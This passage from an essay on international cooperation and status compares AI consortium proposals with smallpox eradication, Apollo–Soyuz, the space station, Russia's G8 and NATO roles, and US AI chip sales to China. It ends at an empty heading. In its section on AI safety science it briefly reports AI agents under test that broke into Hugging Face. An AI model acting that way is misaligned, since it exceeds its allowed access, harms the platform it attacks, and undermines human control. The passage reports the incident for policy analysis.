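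*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Any state could join and share the benefits, and the United States and China might champion the project together. The paper suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both. It too leaves out a voting rule. It calls for broad participation in the ban on outside development but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so a rival's standing would depend heavily on whether its scientists were admitted to that research. If Chinese scientists failed the security checks, China would formally be a member but would in practice be treated with suspicion.

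### Leaks, delay and the leader's reluctance

Each additional partner adds another way for secrets to leak. Intelsat dealt with this by sharing satellite inventions but exempting everything to do with launchers, because the same rockets could carry warheads. AI can't be divided so cleanly, because one model can serve both civilian and military purposes. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, so that nobody can use them unless two-thirds agree, and starting with countries that already share intelligence. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate their facility from the internet, divide the research into compartments and monitor the staff.

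These measures suit a group of allies. Applied to a rival member, they would restrict its access and show publicly that the other members do not trust it. Goldstein and Salib avoid this problem by welcoming leaks between the two countries' researchers, because they want both countries to reach each advance together. Their proposal does not address theft by anyone else, and it requires the leading country to give up its lead.

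Joint projects may also make decisions too slowly. Intelsat's early record is encouraging, since only two years passed between the American law and the interim agreements. But the United States moved that fast by negotiating with a small group of friendly countries, and the later talks among dozens of members took much longer. MacAskill admits that bureaucracy could cause an AI project to fall behind its competitors or mishandle a dangerous system. He replies that most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. The partners would then have formal power only over the major decisions, as in the first row of the table. He also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it has enough of a lead to pause when necessary.

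The country leading in AI may see no reason to share control. MacAskill lists several reasons for the United States to join a joint project. Partners would share the cost, contribute researchers and secure the supply of chips, and they could threaten to withhold essential machinery if it refused. He adds that the United States would give up little because it would still control most of what happens. These are much better reasons to share control with the Netherlands or Japan than with China, which has less that the United States needs. Goldstein and Salib argue instead that a country losing the race might attack before its rival's advantage became permanent, so even the leader is safer if both obtain the technology at once. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside.

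Whether the leader's advantage is expected to grow or shrink may matter more than any of these arguments. In 1964 the United States accepted less influence later in exchange for early control because everyone thought its advantage would fade. Forethought concedes that Washington may be less willing to make that trade if American dominance in AI is expected to grow. A rival would also have less reason to believe a promise of better terms later. MacAskill's draft treaty would replace its interim rules no more than five years after the project achieves AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the leader might be too strong for anyone to hold it to the agreement.

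## Shared credit in smallpox eradication, joint spaceflight and AI safety science

A leading power can share credit with its rivals even if it refuses to share control. The United States and the Soviet Union shared credit for eradicating smallpox and for a joint space flight in 1975, and Chinese and Western scientists now write joint reports on AI safety. If rivals cooperate more readily when each can claim the achievement, these projects should provide evidence of it.

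### Smallpox, 1958–1980

*40 Years without Smallpox* estimates that smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers could still bring it in from Asia. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it everywhere. The Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO in 1949 and had only just returned. At that year's WHO assembly in Minneapolis, Zhdanov quoted Thomas Jefferson's letter of congratulation to Edward Jenner, the English pioneer of vaccination, which was a graceful way to include his American hosts in the story.

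The WHO pooled freeze-dried vaccine from the Soviet Union and another type from Cuba in an account that supplied national campaigns, according to *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*. A government close to Washington could draw on this account without taking aid from Moscow, and the Soviet Union could still publicise its gift. By the end of the campaign, the Soviet Union had given about 1.4 billion doses, including those it sent directly to countries such as India.

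The arrangement did not bring in the Americans at first. *Smallpox Eradication* describes eight years of little progress, when the WHO had few staff and little money for smallpox. Malaria eradication, which the United States had championed, took a fifth or more of the WHO's funds in the 1960s. The turning point came in 1967, when the WHO began an intensified programme and American teams joined the work in West and Central Africa. The WHO asked for an American director and got Donald Henderson, of the US government's disease control agency.

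*Smallpox Eradication* says that an American, D. A. Henderson, was chosen to lead the new programme because the United States had helped propose it. But Henderson recalled in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that Marcelino Candau, the head of the WHO, did not believe eradication was possible, and he said elsewhere that Candau wanted an American to take the blame for the failure. Any arrangement for sharing credit also determines who is blamed if the project fails, and partners may care more about that when they doubt it will work.

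The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in May 1980 the WHO's assembly declared the disease eradicated. Because the achievement belonged to the WHO, neither superpower had to concede it to the other. The two countries also claimed credit for mostly different contributions. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and given most of the early vaccine, while Americans had directed it and helped develop its most effective tactic, finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. Both claims leave out the WHO's own earlier interest in smallpox, which *Re-assessing the Foundations* traces back to 1948, and the health workers in the affected countries, who gave most of the vaccinations.

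Credit probably did not make the rivals cooperate. Each wanted smallpox gone so that it could stop vaccinating its own people, neither could eradicate it alone, and neither lost anything if the other also benefited. Shared ownership probably removed an obstacle to something both already wanted. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) treats vaccine research as one of the most productive contacts of the Cold War. In 1959, for instance, Soviet doctors gave an American scientist's oral polio vaccine to millions of children, which supplied the evidence he needed at home. But the smallpox campaign had no visible effect on the superpowers' quarrels, and smallpox was declared eradicated five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

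### Apollo–Soyuz, 1975

In May 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz. On earlier craft, one ship carried a probe and the other a cone-shaped socket to receive it. For the joint flight, engineers from both countries designed a mechanism that was the same on both ships. Each ship had a ring with three guide plates. One crew extended its ring while the other kept its own retracted. The plates slid past each other, latches caught, and the extended ring pulled the ships together.

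One ship therefore still had to be passive in each docking, but the two could swap roles. Apollo was active when they met on 17 July 1975, and Soyuz was active when they docked again two days later. The design was also good engineering, because a ship with such a collar could in principle rescue any other ship that had one, and this made equal treatment easy to agree on.

The organisers balanced almost everything else. The commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands through the open hatch. The crews visited each other's ships, exchanged flags and spoke each other's languages. Before the flight, the Americans became the first foreign crew to inspect the Soyuz and its launch site. NASA called the mission the Apollo–Soyuz Test Project and the Soviet Union called it Soyuz–Apollo, so each side put its own ship first.

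Despite this courtesy, each side thought poorly of the other's equipment. Soviet engineers considered Apollo complicated and dangerous, and the astronauts complained about the Soyuz until the American project manager warned them not to do so in front of reporters. NASA feared that a slight might make the Soviet Union withdraw. Afterwards, the Soviet press implied that its country led in space, while American reports called the Soyuz primitive. Shared credit did not require the two publics to agree on who was ahead, and it was easier to arrange because they read different newspapers.

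The United States, as the leader, gave up some status by sharing the flight. It had landed men on the Moon six times and the Soviet Union never had, and American critics complained that the flight put the two programmes on an equal footing. Washington could accept this because one symbolic mission did not threaten its lead.

Better relations made the flight possible, but there is much less evidence that the flight improved them. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's adviser, told a NASA official: "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do." The thaw ended within a few years. President Reagan let the space agreement lapse in 1982 after Poland's government imposed martial law, and no American craft docked with a Russian one again until 1995. Stafford and Leonov stayed friends for life, and by 1995 engineers could use an updated version of the 1975 docking mechanism.

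### The space station and China's exclusion

In 1993 the United States and its partners invited Russia to join what became the International Space Station. Besides status, Russia received about $400 million from the United States for joint work, and it agreed to curtail a sale of rocket technology to India. The United States wanted Russian rocket engineers employed at home rather than selling missile technology abroad.

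The 1998 space station treaty was carefully worded on rank. It describes a "genuine partnership" but gives the United States the lead in overall management. It assigns the station's foundation to the United States and Russia, because of their long experience, and supporting contributions to Europe, Japan and Canada. Russia thus accepted a rank below the United States but above the other partners. Both countries could also claim credit for starting the station, since Russia built the first module and the United States paid for and owned it.

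Russia and the United States kept running the International Space Station together after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, though their partnership had prevented neither. Pride in a shared achievement may have helped, but neither country could easily have run the station alone. The Russian segment keeps it in orbit, and the American segment supplies most of the electricity. For nine years after NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on a Russian Soyuz.

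China was not a partner in the International Space Station, though a Chinese minister said in 2007 that the country hoped to join. In 2011 Congress, citing security and human rights, barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific authorisation, and it has renewed the ban since. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the work will not transfer sensitive technology.

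China launched a small test station that September and completed a permanent one in 2022. Beijing had approved the plan in 1992, before China was excluded, so exclusion did not drive the decision to build. But the ban ensured that the United States would have no share in the station. China has since worked with the United Nations to offer other countries room for experiments aboard, so it now decides whom to admit.

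### Who signs AI safety science

Joint work on AI safety began with scientists acting in a personal capacity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. Their conveners include two Turing Award winners, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

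More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy AI systems and keeping control of them once they are in use. The Singapore Consensus argues that rivals can share some safety research without losing their competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety. Because the document was named after the host city, neither Washington nor Beijing appeared to be following the other.

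Governments have more of a stake in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and which the countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yao and a Tsinghua colleague, Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. But China's share of the credit is small. Both lead writers work in Europe or independently, the secretariat was British and Canadian, and the long list of companies that reviewed drafts includes no Chinese AI developer.

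The United States had backed the first edition in 2025. It commented on drafts of the second but then declined to support it, as Bengio confirmed. The Commerce Department gave no reason.

The United States objected more openly to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing". An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

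Here the leader turned down AI cooperation, although concern for standing is supposed to make the rival refuse. The United States may have refused because equal footing would lower its position more than any other country's. The panel's first report, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), puts about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But the Trump administration also dislikes international bodies in general, and left the WHO in January 2026, so its refusal may have little to do with AI.

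As of late 2026, the UN panel's co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino-American journalist Maria Ressa, and its members serve until 2029. In July it presented its report in Geneva at a meeting open to all 193 UN members, to which the United States sent a working-level official. In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief found that stopping the incident did not guarantee that humans could control more capable agents.

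Neither the UN's AI panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* recommends policies, which makes both easier for governments to support and to ignore afterwards. Member governments of the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each report, so they find it harder to disown, but a full cycle takes six or seven years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts how developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. As a result, the AI panel can publish every year, but no government has endorsed its conclusions.

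### Whether Chinese participation changed anyone's conduct

There is no clear case of a government changing its AI policy because Chinese scientists helped write a report or lead a dialogue. The United States supported the *International AI Safety Report* and later stopped supporting it, and China was taking part at both times.

The most promising evidence on the Chinese side is Xi Jinping's remark at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI must always stay under human control. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the remark closely matched what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. But China had used almost the same words in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, before any of the joint reports existed.

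The timing does not suggest that the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident influenced the American side either. That week the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents, as part of a new official dialogue. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the negotiators met on 20 September. The panel released its brief the next day, so the incident itself is a likelier cause of the proposal. President Trump then told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

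Scientists may have a slower influence that is harder to trace. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. China's revised AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses the loss of human control, a central subject of the dialogues. Chinese officials have not explained what led them to this concern, which could also have come from their own advisers or from watching the technology improve.

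Meanwhile, China has been gaining recognition elsewhere. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no major Western democracy as a member. China has less need of a modest share in another country's institution when it can found its own.

### What joint safety work could give away

Much safety research is also useful for other purposes. Training a model on human judgements of its answers began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Researchers testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon need to know what good help would look like. A list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to attackers as well as to the people repairing the safeguards.

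Joint work benefits the leader if the reduced danger from accidents and misuse outweighs the lost advantage. Smallpox was an easy case because a vaccine gives its owner little power over anyone else. AI safety is a harder case, and a rival that feels safer might also decide to move faster.

In a 2025 paper on technical cooperation between rivals, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues ask whether each kind of AI safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification could, for example, let one state check how another uses its data centres without seeing the models inside. Each side also needs the other to trust this research, so joint authorship would serve a practical purpose as well as give the weaker party recognition.

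Knowledge can also flow toward the leader. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it makes an offer of shared science look like intelligence gathering. Lim and Kok describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft, though the experts they consulted still saw room to cooperate on common weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

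Even there, the same skills serve both defence and attack. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that his team had tried to fight off the July attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. At the same meeting, Pakistan warned against safety measures that deny technology to others. If the United States withholds whatever might be misused, it will also withhold some of what its partners need to protect themselves, and they may turn to China for it.

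Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that a Soviet team sent to India in 1967 to help eradicate smallpox brought back an especially virulent strain. The Soviet military then developed it as a weapon. Keeping Soviet doctors out of India might have denied the military that strain, though it could probably have found another. Excluding them would also have put the largest supply of donated vaccine at risk.

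## Russia in the G8 and the NATO-Russia councils, 1991–2014

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council but had only half the Soviet population and none of the old allies in eastern Europe. Western governments wanted Russia to continue its democratic and market reforms and, from the mid-1990s, to tolerate the eastward expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance. They offered it places in the Group of Seven (G7), the annual summit of the leading industrial democracies, and in two successive joint councils with NATO. These seats gave Russia visible standing but little control over decisions.

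### From seven to eight

Russia joined the G7 gradually. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, attended the final hours of the 1991 London summit (VOA, *Russia To Host G-8 Summit in 2006*, 2002). Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, joined the political discussions in 1994. According to Medish (2006), in *Russia — Odd Man Out in the G-8*, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, pushed for Russian membership to reward Yeltsin for his reforms and encourage him to continue them. Dobson (2018) adds that Russia received membership in exchange for accepting NATO expansion.

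Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki in March 1997 on how to present Russia's place in the summits. In the White House's *Working Lunch with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), a declassified record, Clinton calls this one of two matters "of symbolic importance". Russia would attend that year's Denver summit from the start, and all eight leaders would hold one press conference and leave together. The seven would discuss any financial business in a "low-key meeting" with no separate press conference. Two months later, in the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), Clinton promised to "play down the Seven", who would still exclude Russia from part of the work, but less visibly.

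The two presidents soon described the deal differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin's G-7 Remarks Mark Point of Potential Discord* reports that within a week Yeltsin told Russians that Clinton had promised full membership. Clinton had publicly promised only a substantially larger role at a "Summit of the Eight". In Denver, Clinton told reporters that Russia was "fully included" (Clinton 1997), but Diplomatic Courier's *A Failed Political Exercise* notes that the G7 countries issued a separate statement on economic matters.

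The group officially became the G8 at Birmingham in May 1998. The G8 Research Group's *From Denver 1997 to Birmingham 1998* (1998) suggested that the new name might be "a mere technicality", because the G7 finance ministers had just met without Russia. Sergei Dubinin, the head of Russia's central bank, objected to his country's "unequal" role and said he would skip the part of the meeting he was invited to.

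The seven had a practical reason to keep Russia out of their financial talks. Russia was borrowing heavily from the IMF, where the seven held nearly half the votes, so a Russian minister at those talks would have been discussing his own country's loans. In August 1998, three months after the Birmingham summit, Russia defaulted on part of its debt.

In 2002 the G8 leaders agreed that Russia would chair the group and host its summit in 2006, citing Russia's "remarkable economic and democratic transformation" (G8, 2002). DW's *From the G8 with Love* (2002) reported that President Vladimir Putin would now have an equal voice on economic questions too. But the other seven members' finance ministers and central bankers kept meeting without Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Group of Eight (G8) Industrialized Nations*. Medish, a former Clinton official, approved of this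 exclusion and by 2006 doubted that Russia belonged in the group at all, since it was moving away from democracy.

### A voice without a veto

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO, partly out of fear of Russia. Yeltsin told Clinton in 1995 that he saw "nothing but humiliation" for Russia in NATO's expansion, according to the National Security Archive. At Helsinki he called a NATO-Russia agreement "a forced step" that might limit the damage. The White House's *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997) records that he wanted a legally binding text, an assurance that NATO would take Russia's views into account, and no movement of nuclear or conventional arms into the new member states. He also wanted a private "gentlemen's agreement" that no former Soviet republic would ever join.

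Clinton refused the private agreement, arguing that it would leak, terrify smaller countries and signal to the world that NATO was still organised against Russia. He also rejected a legally binding text because opponents in the US Senate could have delayed it for two years.

That afternoon Clinton and Yeltsin rehearsed their press conference, according to the White House's *Afternoon Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997). Clinton asked that neither side use the word "concessions", so that nobody would keep score. Yeltsin preferred to say that he still opposed NATO enlargement but accepted an agreement with the alliance to reduce the ill effects. He also worried that an American investment package would look like "sort of a bribe" to make Russia accept enlargement.

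NATO and Russian leaders signed the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* in Paris on 27 May 1997. It set up a Permanent Joint Council, in which foreign ministers and defence ministers would each meet twice a year and ambassadors every month. NATO's secretary general, a rotating member state and Russia would chair it jointly. NATO members stated that they had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory. They also said that, in the foreseeable security environment, they would not permanently station substantial additional combat forces there.

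The NATO-Russia Founding Act gave neither side a veto over the other's actions. In *Remarks on the NATO-Russia Founding Act and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) told Americans that Russia would have "a voice in but not a veto over NATO's business". NATO (1997) said that the joint council would stay separate from the North Atlantic Council, where the alliance makes its decisions, and that the Act was "not meant as a compensation" for enlargement. Henry Kissinger and some Republicans still thought Clinton had given away too much, and Kissinger feared that constant consultation would become a veto in practice. Declassified UK, by contrast, concludes from British government files that the Act was a public relations exercise that Yeltsin had requested.

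After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin supported the American campaign in Afghanistan, and NATO offered Russia a more equal role. Under the Permanent Joint Council, the nineteen allies had usually agreed a position before meeting Russia, an arrangement diplomats called "19+1". Agence Europe's *Setting up of new NATO/Russia Council at formal ceremony in Rome* (2002) describes its replacement, a council that met "at twenty". Under the founding declaration (NATO, 2002), members would work as "equal partners in areas of common interest", speak for their own countries and decide by consensus. NATO's secretary general alone would chair the new council, whereas Russia had shared the chair of the old one.

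| Forum | What Russia received | What the others kept |
|---|---|---|
| G8, from 1998 | a seat at the leaders' summit and, in 2006, the presidency | the seven's meetings of finance ministers and central bankers |
| Permanent Joint Council, 1997–2002 | regular consultation and a share of the chair | NATO's own decisions, and the habit of agreeing a position first |
| NATO-Russia Council, from 2002 | an equal seat and a veto over the council's decisions | NATO's own decisions, including the admission of new members |

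The new council decided by consensus, so all twenty members had the same voting power, but only over what the council itself did. If Russia blocked a proposal, the other nineteen could adopt it in the North Atlantic Council. Russia could therefore stop joint projects, such as exercises or work on terrorism, but not the NATO policies it disliked.

### Kosovo, missile defence and enlargement

The first serious test came within two years. On 24 March 1999, twelve days after the three new members joined, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression of Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign, because Russia would have vetoed it. NATO's action weakened the veto, which Gromyko had defended in 1946 and which was the one formal right that still put Russia in the first rank. Russia withdrew from the Permanent Joint Council in protest.

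The G8 was more useful to Moscow. On 6 May the eight foreign ministers agreed principles for a settlement, which the Security Council included in its resolution of 10 June. A Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped persuade the Yugoslav president to accept. Russia had some influence this time because the others needed its support for a UN mandate and its contacts in Belgrade. The G8 seat did not create that leverage but gave Russia a convenient place to use it. When Russia then asked for its own peacekeeping sector in Kosovo, NATO refused, and some 200 Russian soldiers raced to occupy Pristina airport before the alliance could reach it.

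Russia was consulted on missile defence but could not delay American decisions. At Helsinki, Clinton had called the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile systems the "cornerstone of strategic stability". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave it, and the withdrawal took effect sixteen days after the new council's founding in Rome. In 2007, the United States planned to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Putin unsuccessfully offered joint use of a radar in Azerbaijan instead.

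In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev proposed that Russia and NATO divide the defence of Europe into sectors, with each side shooting down missiles that crossed its own. The two would have governed the system jointly, but NATO would have depended on Russia to protect some of its members, including states that had joined because they feared Russia. NATO instead offered two separate systems that would exchange data, and it refused Moscow's request for a legal guarantee that its interceptors would never threaten Russian missiles.

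NATO also continued to enlarge. Seven more countries joined in 2004, including the three Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had annexed. In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, without saying when. Putin attended a NATO-Russia Council meeting at the same summit, but the council had no authority over the declaration.

War broke out between Russia and Georgia that August. The 2002 declaration let any member call an extraordinary meeting of the council, but Russia's envoy complained that the United States had blocked his request for one. NATO then suspended formal meetings, and resumed them in 2009 although Russian troops were still in two breakaway regions of Georgia. In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. The other seven G8 members refused to attend the summit Russia was due to host in Sochi and met without it in Brussels. On 1 April NATO suspended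 practical cooperation but left ambassadors free to meet. The 1997 Founding Act had called the joint council the principal venue for consultation "in times of crisis", yet one side or the other stopped using it normally in each of these three crises. *Russia's history myths unmasked* (Lozo, 2026) suggests that the Act may officially still be in force.

Russia was a full member of the G8, and three months from hosting its summit, when it took Crimea in 2014. In The Moscow Times' *Trump Laments Russia's Absence From the G8* (2025), President Trump nonetheless says that Putin was "very insulted" by the exclusion that followed, and that the wider war that began in 2022 would not have happened if Russia had stayed. Russia's foreign minister said in 2014 that it would not cling to the G8. Russia had less standing to lose by leaving because it already belonged to the larger G20 and to the BRICS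 group with Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

### Whether the West denied Russia status

Heller and Koschut observe in *Power-status Figurations in the Security Relations between Russia and the West* that Western politicians often say Russia received too much status after the Cold War, while the dominant view in Moscow is that it received too little. Larson and Shevchenko are closer to Moscow's view, arguing that Russia was offered symbols instead of a say in decisions. They say Putin helped the United States after September 2001 in the hope of an equal partnership, but the United States then withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and NATO expanded to the Baltic. In *International Security in Practice* (2010), Vincent Pouliot draws on dozens of interviews about diplomacy between NATO and Russia. He finds that it had become normal for the former enemies to settle matters by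 talking, but that struggles over symbolic power had limited the improvement in relations since enlargement began.

Others think the West treated Russia generously. Russia joined the G8 with a smaller economy than any other member, gained admission to the Paris Club of creditor governments, and shared the lead on the space station. They think it really wanted control over its neighbours. In an interview with Chervinska in *Contested European Landscapes*, the political scientist Paul D'Anieri says he thinks Russia aspires to the great-power politics of the years before the First World War. In T. V. Paul's terms, Russia received institutional accommodation but wanted territorial accommodation. Britain had made a similar territorial concession to the United States in the Americas, partly at Canada's expense. NATO had less room to make one to Russia, because Poland and the Baltic states were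 asking to join and had a say in their own future.

A third group gives status a smaller role. According to *The Policy World Meets Academia*, many realists considered NATO expansion and Western support for Kosovo needlessly provocative. A state can object to a hostile alliance on its border without caring about prestige. Domestic power may matter even more. The National Security Archive judges that Yeltsin cared most in 1995 about Clinton's help with his re-election. Putin later saw popular uprisings overthrow governments in Georgia and Ukraine, and faced large protests at home in 2011 and 2012. The crisis of 2014 began with a quarrel over a Ukrainian trade agreement with the European Union, when Ukrainian law ruled out joining NATO. This weakens the case that the alliance was the main cause, though Russia may have expected the law to change.

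Paul (2025), in *Status Recognition and Great Power Conflicts Today*, outlines a book project that combines some of these explanations. He asks when great powers abandon fairly peaceful strategies for reasons of status, and examines how they respond to one another and what role domestic coalitions play. The role of coalitions resembles the argument about Japan, whose hardliners used foreign snubs against moderate opponents. If domestic coalitions matter in this way, the same seat could satisfy one Russian government but be useless to the next.

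### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Motives of status and security are hard to tell apart because, as E-International Relations' *Putin and the Two Fears of the Prince* points out, a state with a reputation for power is also safer. Looking at what Russian leaders asked for in secret can help separate the two, since a secret promise confers no status. At Helsinki, Yeltsin was willing to keep the promise about the former Soviet republics secret, which suggests that he wanted the limit on NATO for its own sake, or to calm leaders in his parliament. He also cared about appearances, and told Clinton how hard it would be to go home without seeming to have accepted enlargement.

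Requests that would raise Russia's standing while hurting it materially would be evidence on the other side. Yeltsin resented that American trade law did not class Russia as a market economy. US officials told him twice in 1997 that market-economy status might expose Russian exports to harsher rules, and he still wanted it. But he had also complained about American anti-dumping duties, which the law calculates differently for non-market economies, so he may have expected the change to bring a commercial gain.

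The timing of Russia's complaints gives only mixed support to a status explanation. In 2002, when Russia gained its equal seat and the promise of the G8 presidency, it reacted calmly to the end of the missile treaty. In July 2006 it hosted the summit, the high point of its recognition, and seven months later Putin attacked American dominance and NATO expansion in a speech in Munich. Larson and Shevchenko could reply that he had learned how little the seats were worth. But high oil prices had also made Russia strong enough to risk voicing objections it had held since the 1990s.

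Finland's entry into NATO in 2023 more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, but Russia responded mildly. If fear of NATO forces drove Russian policy, the response should have been stronger, although most of Russia's army was busy in Ukraine. The mild response fits better with a claim to control former Soviet republics, since Finland was never one.

Private Russian records from Putin's years would be better evidence than any of this, but his archives are closed. Historians have such records for Stalin's handling of the Baruch Plan, while this section relies on American notes of the Helsinki conversations. No one tested the most informative alternative, which was to give Russia a real vote on some shared military matter that did not involve its neighbours' freedom to choose their allies.

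## American AI chip offers to China, 2025–2026

Western governments gave Russia visible standing but little control. The United States did almost the reverse when it sold AI chips to China in 2025 and 2026. It offered something Chinese companies badly wanted, while a member of the US cabinet said on television that the chips were inferior and meant to create dependence. Beijing then kept most of them out. The case shows a rival power partly refusing a real benefit, but it is an imperfect test of a benefit offer because Washington wanted rare-earth exports in return and did not ask China to limit its AI development.

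The chips come from Nvidia, an American company whose processors train and run many of the world's most advanced AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits.

### The H20 and Lutnick's interview

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 as well. Chinese officials still seemed keen on Nvidia. According to Fortune, Vice Premier He Lifeng told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that month that China welcomed American companies such as his to expand there. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would soon resume H20 sales, because the administration had signalled that it would grant licences.

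The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed the decision on CNBC the next day. Quartz quotes him saying that China would not get America's best chips, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", but the fourth best. He said the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, while selling enough chips that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", the hardware and software on which they build their products. Lutnick also linked the sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best* (2025). The same day, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and spoke of taking market share from Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

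A week after Lutnick's remarks, China's internet regulator sent an informal notice telling large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop placing new H20 orders until it had finished a security review, according to TipRanks' *U.S. Official's Insulting Remarks Reportedly Irked China Against Nvidia's AI Chips*. The state planning agency separately asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* reports that companies that ignored the internet regulator risked large fines.

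The authorities cited security. In August the Financial Times reported another reason, in a passage quoted in Arpu's *The Lutnick Insult*. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the decisions told the newspaper that some of China's senior leaders had found Lutnick's comments "insulting", and that policymakers had therefore looked for ways to restrict purchases.

### The H200 and its conditions

Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set the terms in January 2026. It would now review licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

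BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached many conditions to chip exports to China. The seller had to certify that exports would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers needed. A US-headquartered laboratory had to test samples in the United States before export. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the seller had to give BIS a list of remote users in China. A 25 per cent tariff applied when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China.

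The conditions also ranked the United States above China by limiting sales of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. BIS explained that it wanted to maintain American technological superiority and to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities did not exceed America's. This was close to what Lutnick had said, but in much drier language. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, put it more mildly in a published statement, saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

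### Deliveries and the remote-access rule

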